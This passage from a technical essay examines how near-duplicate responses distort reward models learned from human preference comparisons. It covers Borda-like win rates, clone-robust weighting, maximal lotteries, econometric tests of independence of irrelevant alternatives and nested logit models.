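This improvement came mainly from giving the judge relevant options to choose between. The judge always favoured a single value, so the experiments did not include divided tastes. They also did not compare pairwise and listwise losses. More varied choice sets should also reduce vote-splitting, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure that. Unlike the training experiments, their Community Alignment dataset includes annotators who disagree, with at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts. But three of the four responses that open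 each conversation were generated under an instruction to differ, so near-duplicates should be rarer there than in ordinary preference data.

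## How near-duplicates change rewards learned from pairs alone

In the examples with two tastes, a reward model fitted to comparisons of every pair ranked the responses correctly because there were only two kinds of response. Annotators split evenly between near-duplicates of the same kind, so only comparisons between the two kinds affected the order, and the kind preferred by the majority won those. With three kinds of response, near-duplicates of one can change the order of the other two.

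### Average win rates and the Borda count

Suppose annotators compare three responses in pairs. They prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 80 per cent. These figures can arise even if every annotator is consistent, for example if 50 per cent rank the responses ABC from best to worst, 10 per cent BAC, 20 per cent BCA and 20 per cent CAB. A majority prefers A to each of the other responses, so A is what social choice theory calls a Condorcet winner.

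Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 80%. A's average win rate is (0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 0.65, and B's is (0.30 + 0.80)/2 = 0.55. If two copies of C are added, and annotators split evenly between any two of the three versions of C, A's average becomes (0.70 + 3 × 0.60)/4 = 0.625 and B's becomes (0.30 + 3 × 0.80)/4 = 0.675. B now ranks above A because its 80% win rate against C counts three times. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for A and B also change order.

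| Response | Average win rate, C once | Average win rate, C three times | Score, C once | Score, C three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

With the copies in the data, the fitted model predicts that 54 per cent of people would choose B over A, when only 30 per cent would.

Scores follow average win rates because the best fit makes each response's predicted total number of wins equal its actual total. If every pair is compared equally often, each response's predicted and actual average win rates are therefore equal too. If we also count each response as tying with itself, which doesn't affect the order, the predicted average win rate of a response with score *t* is the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all responses *z*, where σ is the logistic function and *r*(*z*) is the score of *z*. This function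 is the same for every response and rises with *t*, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and credits Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the result for RLHF in 2023.

Researchers often add a penalty on large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, work out its effect. With *m* responses and a penalty of (λ/2) Σ *r*(*y*)², the fitted scores satisfy

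actual average win rate of *y* = predicted average win rate of *y* + (λ/*m*) *r*(*y*).

(The paper has λ where the derivation gives λ/*m*.) The right-hand side still increases with the score, so the penalty does not change the order.

The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, also produces this order. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and an option's total is proportional to its average win rate. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours options that many people find acceptable over options with a narrower majority behind them, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same criticism and also criticises the rule's sensitivity to clones. The case for B as the broadly acceptable choice was equally strong before the copies were added, when A was ahead.

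In practice a language model supplies the responses, so each kind appears as often as the model writes it. In the example, A leads B only if C's kind makes up less than half of all responses. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of responses on average, so a share above half is plausible.

Changing the loss function does not necessarily help. IPO, a relative of DPO, fits score differences by least squares. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) prove in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* that, when annotators give full rankings, IPO makes score differences proportional to differences in average win rate. Two copies of C would therefore put B ahead under IPO too.

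Copies would barely change the learned scores if a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the choices. By the product rule, annotators would prefer A to C about 90 per cent of the time, not 60. A would win more often than B against any opponent, so no mix of opponents could put B ahead. If each copy took C's score, the old score differences would still fit every comparison, and only sampling error and the penalty on large scores could change them.

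### A definition of robustness

Procaccia and colleagues define a property that would rule out such reversals. They represent each response as a point in a space, such as a text embedding, and assume that how much an annotator likes a response changes gradually with distance. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε above zero such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two scores within δ of each other and changes no existing response's score by more than δ. They assume that the recorded win rates equal the true ones before and after the addition, so the definition does not account for sampling error.

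This is stricter than independence of clones in voting theory, which concerns only the winner, and arguably too strict. The penalty on large scores makes the scores sum to zero, so adding a copy of a low-scoring response raises them all by roughly the same amount. With a small penalty, this shift hardly changes the predicted choices, but the shift still counts as a failure.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit also fails, using an example with three types of annotator. Each type chooses by a Bradley-Terry model with exponentiated scores of 100, 10 and 1 for its first, second and third choices. The first type, 40 per cent of the population, ranks X first, then Y, then Z. The second and third types, 30 per cent each, rank them Z, X, Y and Y, Z, X. Across the whole population, annotators prefer X to Y 64 per cent of the time, Y to Z 64 per cent and Z to X 55 per cent. These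 majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

X has the highest average win rate at 0.54, compared with 0.50 for Y. Adding an exact copy of Z to the data lowers X to 0.51 and raises Y to 0.55, because Z usually beats X and usually loses to Y. The top response changes even though the distance between Z and its copy is zero, so the standard fit fails for every choice of ε.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. Under a rule that merges all responses closer than some threshold, a response just inside the threshold adds nothing, while one just outside counts in full.

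### When responses share parameters

These results assume that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters, and near-duplicates can expose another failure. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how the proof uses near-duplicates.

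Each response has two features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. One group of annotators prefers responses with a higher total of the two features, and the other prefers a lower first feature. They disagree about every pair of the responses (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and for suitable group sizes the best-fitting reward depends only on the first feature. The proof then adds a near-duplicate of each response. For example, the near-duplicate of (0, 0) might be (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer it to the original, because its total is higher and its first feature is lower. But the learned reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it is lower for the near-duplicate. Correcting this mistake would barely reduce the loss on this pair, since the two scores are nearly equal either way, and it would worsen the fit to the other comparisons.

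Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded parameters. They also find that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences when the comparisons point evenly in all directions of the feature space and all have the same length in that space. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. They see the result as a reason to choose or reweight the comparisons more carefully while keeping the usual training loss.

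### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues propose one such reweighting. They give each response *y* a weight *w*(*y*), the fraction of the embedding space that lies closer to *y* than to any other response in the data. The fit then minimises

−Σ *w*(*y*) *w*(*y*′) *p*(*y*,*y*′) ln σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)) + (λ/2) Σ *w*(*y*) *r*(*y*)²,

where the first sum covers ordered pairs of responses and *p*(*y*,*y*′) is the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *y*′. Responses in crowded regions get small weights, because each is the nearest response for only a small part of the space.

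In the paper's illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their Voronoi cells, the parts of the square nearest to each response, cover 37.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent of it. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's cell to 2.5 per cent. The near-duplicate's cell covers 39.5 per cent, so the two together cover 42 per cent. The other two cells shrink only slightly, to 34 and 24 per cent. If the near-duplicate were closer to the original, their combined share would be closer to the original's earlier 37.5 per cent.

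The proof that this fit is robust changes the old dataset into the new one in three steps. First, the weights shift slightly because the near-duplicate takes a little space from other responses. Second, the original shares its weight with the near-duplicate, which is temporarily given the same win rates, so no score changes. Third, the near-duplicate gets its true win rates, which are close to the original's. The first and third steps each change the scores by at most a constant times √ε, and this bound shrinks to zero with the distance.

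This argument depends on annotators' judgements changing gradually across the embedding space. Correcting a typing error might hardly change a response's embedding, yet 95 per cent of annotators might prefer the corrected version. The guarantee could then apply only at distances too small to matter.

The weighted fit ranks responses by their average win rate, counting each opponent in proportion to its weight. If the kinds A, B and C each occupy a third of the space, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.53 however many exact copies of C there are, including each kind's ties with itself. But if C's kind occupies more than half of the space, B leads even with no copies. The order is stable because the weights depend on how much space each kind occupies instead of how often a language model writes it, but volume in an embedding has no obvious connection with what people want. Halpern and colleagues similarly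 point out that developers must now decide when two responses count as close, instead of detecting duplicates.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tests a different weighting on rankings of whole models, where a developer might enter extra models to raise the rank of another. It replaces Borda points with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In the example with A, B and C, A still leads after two copies of C are added, with 0.64 points per voter to 0.59. But with three copies of A, B leads 0.43 to 0.40 because the copies split A's points. The scheme also needs each voter's complete ranking, which ordinary preference data do not contain.

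### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators. For example, the researchers told it that it really liked food, was mildly interested in romance and was very uninterested in art. The simulated population had the same structure as the one in the proof, with romance, art and food in place of X, Y and Z.

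In one dataset, the descriptions were split evenly among the three topics. The other included a fourth topic, restaurants, so about half of its descriptions were about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and every comparison used newly written descriptions. A small neural network then learned a reward from the embeddings, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 training runs.

Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted fit, the average rewards of the three topics stayed roughly the same.

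The reversal still occurred in the study despite two departures from the theory. Each description appeared in only one comparison, and the annotators did not follow a Bradley-Terry formula. But the researchers chose the population and the extra topic to produce the reversal, and they say that a plain request to describe Paris would probably yield less sharply divided answers. The majorities also formed a cycle, so it is unclear which topic should come first, and no one can say whether the weighted fit's stable answer was right.

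The choice of space is another weakness. To estimate the weights, Procaccia and colleagues scattered 100,000 random points in a cube with 1,500 dimensions, about 50 points for each description. If the cube runs from 0 to 1 on every axis, like the square in the illustration, a typical point is about 22 units from the origin, while text embeddings are only about one unit long. The description nearest to a typical point is then largely the one that points most directly towards the middle of the cube, so a description's weight may have little to do with how many others are close to it. They acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. They repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed embeddings, and romance again came first in both datasets. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with human annotators, or with near-duplicates that arise by chance.

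### Maximal lotteries

Some researchers would give up the single reward. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. In their simulated population, three out of five people preferred blue to red. After RLHF on comparisons of these two colours, the model almost always answered blue. The researchers then added green, which everyone ranked directly below red, and RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red.

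Average win rates explain the switch. Blue's average is 0.60 in both cases, but red's rises from 0.40 to 0.70 because everyone prefers red to green. The reward model still satisfies Luce's condition, as any logit model must, but the ranking it learns violates Arrow's because the order of red and blue changes even though nobody's preference between them does.

Green is a clone of red in the voting-theory sense, but it is not a near-duplicate. If people were indifferent between red and green, red's average win rate would be 0.45 and blue would stay ahead. Red overtakes blue only if more than 80 per cent of people prefer red to green. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of adding a clearly inferior option than of adding a paraphrase.

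The method that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend aims for a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses. Annotators prefer a response drawn from it to one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time. Such a distribution always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability, so the model tuned this way almost always answered blue, with or without green. In the example with A, B and C, the lottery always picks A, however many copies of C are available.

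Adding an exact copy of a response to a maximal lottery also leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged when majorities form a cycle. For X, Y and Z, the probabilities are about 42.5, 15 and 42.5 per cent. If a copy of Z is added, Z and the copy share the 42.5 per cent, and X and Y keep what they had. In a game where two players each pick a response and score the margin by which annotators prefer theirs, a maximal lottery is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. The copy has the same margins as Z, so it gives an opponent no new way to win, and a player gains nothing by moving probability between the two.

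Developers can approximate a maximal lottery by self-play. In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, the language model writes several responses, each response's reward is its average win rate against the others, and the process repeats with the updated model. Responses therefore compete against the model's own latest output instead of a fixed dataset. If copies of C first push the model towards B, A then meets B more often and beats it 70 per cent of the time, which moves the model back towards A. This is one of a family of methods called Nash learning from human feedback.

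The colour experiment made self-play easier than it would be for open-ended text. It had only three possible answers, and the researchers gave the self-play method the recorded vote share for every pair. They also made a tenth of each training batch an even mixture of the three colours so that none would disappear. For open-ended text, another model would have to predict the vote shares, and its errors could differ between near-duplicates.

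Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery however similar they are to the original. For example, if 51 per cent of annotators prefer a polished copy of A to A itself, the copy takes all of A's probability. This is harmless, because the model still gives the same kind of answer. But if A and B were exactly tied, a copy of A that was slightly better than both would also take all of B's probability. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies lotteries that guard against uncertainty about the margins. It proves that adding copies that are no better than the original does not affect these lotteries, as long as any probability a copy receives is counted towards the original.

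### Arguments for keeping a single reward

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF respects majorities better than the Borda result suggests. In many datasets only one annotator judges each pair, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that rewards fitted to such data rank responses by the number of opponents they beat (the Copeland rule), which puts a Condorcet winner first if one exists. When several annotators judge the same pair, developers can get the same result by replacing the votes with the majority's choice. In the example, after the copies of C are added, A beats all four opponents and B beats three, so A stays first.

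With one label per pair, however, the result applies to the winner in the labels, which may not be the winner in the population. If a random annotator judges each of the three pairs once, A wins both its comparisons only 42 per cent of the time. B does so 24 per cent of the time and C 8 per cent. In the remaining 26 per cent, the labels form a cycle. A neural network also gives similar texts similar scores, so it effectively pools labels from many comparisons, and the pooled win rates are again fractions rather than 0 or 1. The Paris study had one label per pair, and its rewards still moved as average win rates would predict.

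Majority verdicts avoid this problem, but copies can still change the ranking. In the cycle, X, Y and Z each beat one opponent. Adding a copy of Z gives Y a second victory and puts Y first. Majority verdicts also treat a 51 per cent preference the same as a 99 per cent one.

Nash learning has a drawback that DPO avoids. Holliday and colleagues prove that, if its KL penalty is below a certain bound, extra support for a response can make the tuned model write it less often. The cycle shows how this can happen without any penalty. If annotators come to prefer X to Y by 69 per cent instead of 64, X's probability in the maximal lottery falls from 42.5 to 37 per cent. The change makes Y a weaker choice, which helps Z, the response that usually loses to Y and beats X. Holliday and colleagues also prove that the order of two stages of Nash learning can affect the final model. The order does not matter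 for DPO in their setting, because each stage multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on that stage's data. However, DPO violates two conditions on adding voters that a standard probabilistic version of the Borda count satisfies.

The best theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is that their worst case is better for the average person than a reward model's. Halpern and colleagues report a result of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) for annotators who value each response between 0 and 1 and choose by Bradley-Terry with their values multiplied by η. When η is large and there is no KL penalty, the response that a reward model ranks first can be worth only about 1/η as much to the average person as the best response, and possibly even less. A maximal lottery is worth at least about 2/η as much as the best response, and no method can improve on that guarantee when each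 annotator judges one pair. These are worst cases, and the gap on ordinary data could be much smaller.

Neither approach can recover average values from pairwise choices. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with two populations that both prefer *a* to *b* a third of the time. In the first, everyone scores *b* higher by 0.69. In the second, half score *b* higher by 6.9 and half score *a* higher by 0.69, so *b*'s average advantage is 3.1. No method can use pairwise win rates to distinguish these populations, however many comparisons it has.

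Maximal lotteries can also fail to give a large minority the response it prefers. In the example with A, B and C, the lottery always picks A, although 40 per cent of annotators prefer C. Offering each user several responses does not help if they are all versions of A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets a goal for systems that offer several responses and proves that drawing more responses from a Nash-trained model does not achieve it. The paper proposes a different game whose solution does.

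## Testing a preference dataset for violations

Near-duplicates distort a fitted reward only when people's choices don't follow the logit model. Developers can test whether the choices follow it, but most preference data lack the repeated comparisons that the clearest tests need.

### Offering the same two responses twice

The most direct test follows the definition of IIA. Some annotators choose between responses A and B, others choose among A, B and a third response, and the developer compares the odds of choosing A over B in the two groups.

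Take the example population in which training on triples reversed the reward, where 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and the third response is a near-duplicate of A. Annotators choose A and B in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 from the pair and 0.3 to 0.4 from the triple. The log-odds of A over B are therefore ln 1.5 and ln 0.75, which differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. Under IIA the difference would be zero.

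With *n* choices from each set, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four expected counts:

1/(0.6*n*) + 1/(0.4*n*) + 1/(0.3*n*) + 1/(0.4*n*) = 10/*n*.

The standard error is therefore √(10/*n*). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level, the difference must be about 2.80 standard errors, which requires about 164 choices per set. Detecting a violation half as large would require roughly four times as many.

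Few developers can put one prompt to 328 people, but they can spread the choices over many prompts. For each prompt, one annotator sees the pair and another sees the triple. The developer keeps only the prompts where one annotator chose A and the other chose B, then applies McNemar's test. Under IIA, A should be the choice from the pair in half of these disagreements, even if A's popularity varies from prompt to prompt. In the example, annotators choose A from the pair and B from the triple on 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent, of prompts, and the reverse on 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. About 190 prompts before any are dropped, with two choices each, would give 80 per cent power.

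The choice from the pair and the choice from the triple must come from different annotators drawn at random. An annotator who picks A from the pair will pick A or its near-duplicate from the triple, and one who picks B from the pair will pick B again. If the same annotator made both choices, there would be no disagreements to count, even though the pooled choices violate IIA.

### Dropping an option from the records

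Economists often have data in which everyone faced the same options, so they devised tests that remove options after the choices have taken place. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed the best-known one, which appeared in a journal in 1984. It applies to a logit model whose scores depend on measured attributes, such as price, through a set of coefficients. The researcher fits the model to all the records, then deletes one or more options, keeps only the people who chose one of the others, and fits it again. Under IIA, both fits estimate the same coefficients, the second less precisely. The test statistic is

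*T* = (*b*₂ − *b*₁)′ (*V*₂ − *V*₁)⁻¹ (*b*₂ − *b*₁),

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the coefficients from the first and second fits, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are their estimated covariance matrices. With a single coefficient, *T* is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between their variances. If the logit model is right, *T* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients to compare.

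Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. When they deleted the no-dryer option, 961 households remained, and the coefficient on operating cost went from −0.013 to −0.036. *T* was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, above the 16.8 needed to reject the logit model at the 1 per cent level.

The test deletes an alternative from the records, but nobody chose from the smaller set, so the test can miss failures that near-duplicates cause. In the triple of A, B and a near-duplicate of A, people choose A 30 times for every 40 times they choose B. Deleting the near-duplicate doesn't change those counts, so the fitted odds stay at 3 to 4 and *T* is zero, even though people prefer A to B by 60 to 40 when offered only those two.

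A second test, which the economists Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao published in 1985, compares likelihoods instead of coefficients. *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Fry and Harris, 1993) describes the steps. The researcher randomly splits the sample in half, fits the model with all options to each half, and averages the two sets of coefficients, with a weight of 1/√2 (about 0.71) on the first set and 0.29 on the second. The researcher then deletes an option from the second half, refits the model there, and calculates twice the amount by which the refit's log-likelihood exceeds that of the averaged coefficients.

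The weight of 1/√2 corrects biases in two earlier tests. A likelihood-ratio statistic has the right distribution only if the gap between the two sets of coefficients varies as much as the refitted coefficients do. If both sets come from the same records, they are correlated and the gap varies too little, so the test rejects too rarely. Estimating them from separate halves makes the gap vary too much, and the test rejects too often. With a weight of *w* on the first half, the excess variance is proportional to 2*w*² − 1, which is zero when *w* = 1/√2.

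The third approach compares the ordinary logit with a nested logit, in which similar options share part of their random utility. A parameter λ measures how much they share, and the nested model reduces to the ordinary logit when λ is 1. The researcher fits both models and doubles the difference in log-likelihood to get the test statistic. In the dryer data, grouping the two kinds of dryer gave an estimated λ of 0.36 and a statistic of 6.8, above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84.

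This test requires the researcher to guess the groups, and a rejection does not confirm the guess. Hausman and McFadden also tried a deliberately implausible model that grouped gas dryers with having no dryer. Its log-likelihood was far below the ordinary logit's, so the likelihood-ratio statistic was negative and unusable. But a related test based on the estimated λ rejected the logit far more strongly than it had with the sensible grouping.

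### Errors in ordinary samples

In Hausman and McFadden's own calculations, which used 1,000 choices among three options and one attribute, their test rejected a true logit model almost exactly as often as it should. Later simulations with more attributes were less favourable. Fok and Paap simulated choices among four options in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (2019). The table gives rejection rates in per cent at a nominal 5 per cent level, and the last two columns adjust for each test's rate of false rejections. In the mixed logit, choosers have different tastes and each follows a logit model.

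| Test | Choices | True logit | Nested logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman-McFadden | 1,000 | 15 | 25 | 7 |
| Hausman-McFadden | 10,000 | 8 | 81 | 49 |
| Small-Hsiao | 1,000 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Small-Hsiao | 10,000 | 5 | 42 | 15 |
| Fok-Paap, all pairs | 1,000 | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| Fok-Paap, all pairs | 10,000 | 5 | 97 | 66 |

With 1,000 choices, the Hausman-McFadden test rejects IIA when it holds three times as often as intended. The Small-Hsiao test has about the right rate of false rejections, but it misses most violations even with 10,000 choices, and its result can change with the random split of the data. Fok and Paap's alternative relies on a property of the logit model: for any two options, the people who chose one or the other must split between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The test checks whether one set of coefficients can satisfy this condition for every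 pair of options. It is clearly the best of the three, but with 1,000 choices it detected a mixed logit, in which tastes vary between people, only 16 per cent of the time. Since varying tastes are a main reason to expect IIA to fail in preference data, failing to reject the logit at this sample size provides little reassurance that IIA holds.

The Hausman-McFadden statistic can be negative, even though a chi-squared variable cannot. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found that 16.2 per cent of the values reported in published studies were negative, and that most researchers took these as support for IIA. The usual formula estimates *V*₂ only from people who chose one of the remaining options, so the difference *V*₂ − *V*₁ need not behave like a variance. Vijverberg recommends averaging over the whole sample, with each person weighted by the estimated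 probability of choosing one of those options. In simulated samples of 1,000, the usual version, adjusted for false alarms, detected only about 11 per cent of the violations that the corrected version detected.

Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, concluded from simulations that tests based on a restricted choice set are "unsatisfactory for applied work". They note that such tests often reject IIA when the options seem distinct and often accept it when the options are close substitutes, which makes the tests especially unsuited to finding near-duplicates. Fry and Harris (1998), in *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, used data on sentences handed down by British magistrates and found that the result can also depend on which test is used.

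### A rejection may mean the scores are wrong

Even a test with accurate error rates does not test IIA alone. Hausman and McFadden stress that theirs is a joint test of IIA and of the variables that determine the scores. In their three-option calculation, the only attribute is 1 for the first option and 0 for the other two, so the logit model must give those two the same score. When the researcher deletes the third option, *T* depends entirely on whether people chose the second and third equally often.

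Suppose people chose the second option more often. IIA may have failed, perhaps because the first and third options are similar and draw choices from the same people, or the second option may be better in a way that the attribute does not record. In the latter case, a logit model with a separate score for each option would fit perfectly, and IIA would not be violated.

Tests that rely on a reward model have the same ambiguity. They can reject IIA because the model overlooks factual errors or rewards length too heavily, even if people's choices satisfy IIA exactly. Comparing the odds of choosing A over B in two choice sets avoids this ambiguity because it requires no scores.

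### Evidence from other kinds of choice

*On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) tests IIA on a variety of datasets. Each test compares random quantities that must have the same distribution if IIA holds. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) cites the results as evidence that many datasets violate IIA.

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) tested IIA against a more specific alternative, a model in which each option in a choice set can raise or lower the appeal of each of the others, and these effects add up. The ordinary logit is a special case of this model, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare the two. The test strongly rejected IIA in two widely used datasets, SFWork and SFShop, which record how people in San Francisco travelled to work and to the shops.

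Adding up pairwise effects keeps the number of parameters manageable. A fully general test would have to allow for a different violation in every choice set, and ten responses form 1,013 sets of two or more. To keep error rates low in the worst case, such a test needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of responses. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which violations matter. This is easy for near-duplicates, because the theory predicts which odds should change and in which direction.

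Researchers can also collect new data to test for IIA violations. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) describes two online surveys in which people judged similarity among the same 100 foods. Two different tests found strong evidence against IIA in both surveys. But judging which foods are alike is a different task from choosing the better answer to a question, so the surveys provide little evidence about how large the violations are in preference data.

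None of these studies tested human preferences between language model responses. It appears unknown whether IIA fails in the public datasets that developers use, and by how much.

### Limits of existing preference data

Most responses in these datasets appear in only one comparison, so developers cannot compare the same odds in two choice sets. They cannot easily solve this by pooling prompts, because IIA can then appear to fail even when it holds on each prompt. For example, developers might sort responses into kinds A, B and C. On one prompt, people prefer A to B by 9 to 1 and almost nobody chooses C. On another, they prefer B to A by 9 to 1, and C takes 90 per cent of the choices when it is available. If the two prompts are equally common, the pooled odds of A against B are 1 to 1 without C and about 4.8 to 1 with it. The test with matched prompts avoids this error because it compares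 choices within each prompt.

The Hausman-McFadden test is difficult to apply to a neural reward model because the network may have billions of coefficients, and very different coefficients can produce the same scores. A developer could make the coefficients comparable by fitting a simple linear reward to fixed text embeddings, but a rejection might then mean only that a linear reward is too crude.

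Datasets with four or more responses per prompt allow a more targeted check. The developer can add a term to each response's score, equal to a coefficient times the response's similarity to the others in the set. The coefficient should be zero if IIA holds and negative if near-duplicates split the vote. A negative coefficient can suggest a violation but not establish one, because it could also come from errors in the reward model, such as overrating common ideas.

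With pairwise data, developers can test the product rule, under which the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. In the earlier example, people preferred A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 80 per cent and A to C 60 per cent, so the three log-odds add up to about 1.83. Developers would need 36 judgements of each pair to detect this violation with 80 per cent power. They would need 27 for the response with a typing error, where 95 per cent of people preferred the corrected copy.

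This test matters to developers who train on pairs, because copies of one response can change the order of two others only if the product rule is violated. Developers who train on larger sets need a different test, because choices can obey the product rule and still violate IIA, as in the example of the pony and two bicycles. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove more broadly that correlated normal utilities can be identified from choices of the best of three but not from pairwise choices.

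Complete rankings contain more evidence. In the earlier triple of A, B and a near-duplicate of A, the odds of A against B for first place are 3 to 4. Under the Plackett-Luce model, their odds for second place should be the same once the near-duplicate has come first. But everyone who ranks the near-duplicate first ranks A above B. Thirty-three rankings would include about ten with the near-duplicate first, and under the model the probability that all ten place A above B is only (3/7)¹⁰, or about 1 in 5,000. However, this also tests whether people rank from the top down, so annotators who start by eliminating the worst response could fail it even if their first choices satisfied IIA.

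### A dataset built for testing

A useful dataset would include the same responses A and B in several choice sets: alone, with a near-duplicate of A, with a near-duplicate of B, and with an unrelated response. The two sets with near-duplicates are the most informative. If people split evenly between A and B when shown only those two, adding a near-duplicate of A should change the odds of A against B to 1 to 2, and adding a near-duplicate of B should change them to 2 to 1. The log-odds then differ by ln 4, twice the difference between a pair and a triple. About 50 choices from each set would be enough to detect this with 80 per cent power. Because both sets have three responses, the effort of reading a third response cannot explain the difference.

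Using evenly matched responses also helps rule out the shape of the noise as the cause of a violation. IIA can fail without any near-duplicates because the noise in people's choices does not have a Gumbel distribution. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) gives an example with two models, a logit and one with a different noise distribution, both with noise that is independent across options. In both, the first option beats the second 88.1 per cent of the time. When a third option is added, the odds stay at 7.4 to 1 under the logit but rise to 13.2 to 1 under the other model. If A and B are equally popular, any model with independent, identically distributed noise must give them equal shares in every set. A change in their odds then points to similarity or to some other effect of the particular response added.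 Lopsided pairs also require more data. Detecting the change in this example would take about 690 choices per set, because so few people choose the less popular option.

The dataset should include direct comparisons between each response and its supposed near-duplicate, with an option to report no preference, to confirm that annotators are indifferent between the two. Each annotator should see only one version of each prompt, assigned at random, with the responses in random order. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* offers a template for the controls, although it tested an AI system rather than people. The study fixed its hypotheses in advance, added both similar and unrelated options, showed the options in every order, and repeated identical queries to measure noise.

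Extending Community Alignment would be a cheaper start, since several people have already chosen from the same four responses on many of its prompts. New annotators could choose between two of the four. Those sets probably contain few near-duplicates, so a developer would also need to add some and collect new choices from the enlarged sets.

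## Nested logit: grouping similar responses

If near-duplicate responses split the vote in a preference dataset, the developer needs a model that accounts for their similarity. Economists most often use nested logit, which sorts options into groups, or nests, and lets options in the same nest share part of their random utility. No published reward model for language model responses appears to use it, so the evidence on how well it works comes from research on travel and shopping.

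### One draw of noise for the whole nest

The ordinary logit gives "feline" its own independent noise, although an annotator who likes "cat" should usually like "feline" too. Nested logit splits the noise of a response *y* in nest *G* into two parts:

U(*y*) = *r*(*y*) + T(*G*) + λX(*y*).

X(*y*) is a standard Gumbel draw specific to *y*. T(*G*) is a draw shared by every response in the nest, with a distribution chosen so that T(*G*) + λX(*y*) is also a standard Gumbel. The dissimilarity parameter λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise is specific to each response. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (Aboutaleb, Ben-Akiva and Jaillet, 2020) gives a covariance formula which implies that the noise terms of two responses in the same nest have correlation 1 − λ², or 0.75 when λ is 0.5.

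The choice probabilities follow from the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel utilities is itself a Gumbel utility with a higher score. Define the inclusive value of a nest as

I(*G*) = ln Σ exp(*r*(*y*)/λ),

where the sum covers the nest's responses in the choice set. The best response in the nest then has utility λI(*G*) plus standard Gumbel noise, independent of the noise in other nests. The contest between nests is therefore an ordinary logit:

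P(*G* | *S*) = exp(λI(*G*)) / Σ exp(λI(*H*)),

with the sum over every nest *H* that has a response in *S*. Inside the winning nest, the shared draw T(*G*) raises or lowers every utility equally and so drops out. What remains is a second logit, with all scores divided by λ:

P(*y* | *G*) = exp(*r*(*y*)/λ) / exp(I(*G*)).

Multiplying the two gives the probability of choosing *y*. This holds even if annotators don't decide in two steps, because the product follows from the noise alone.

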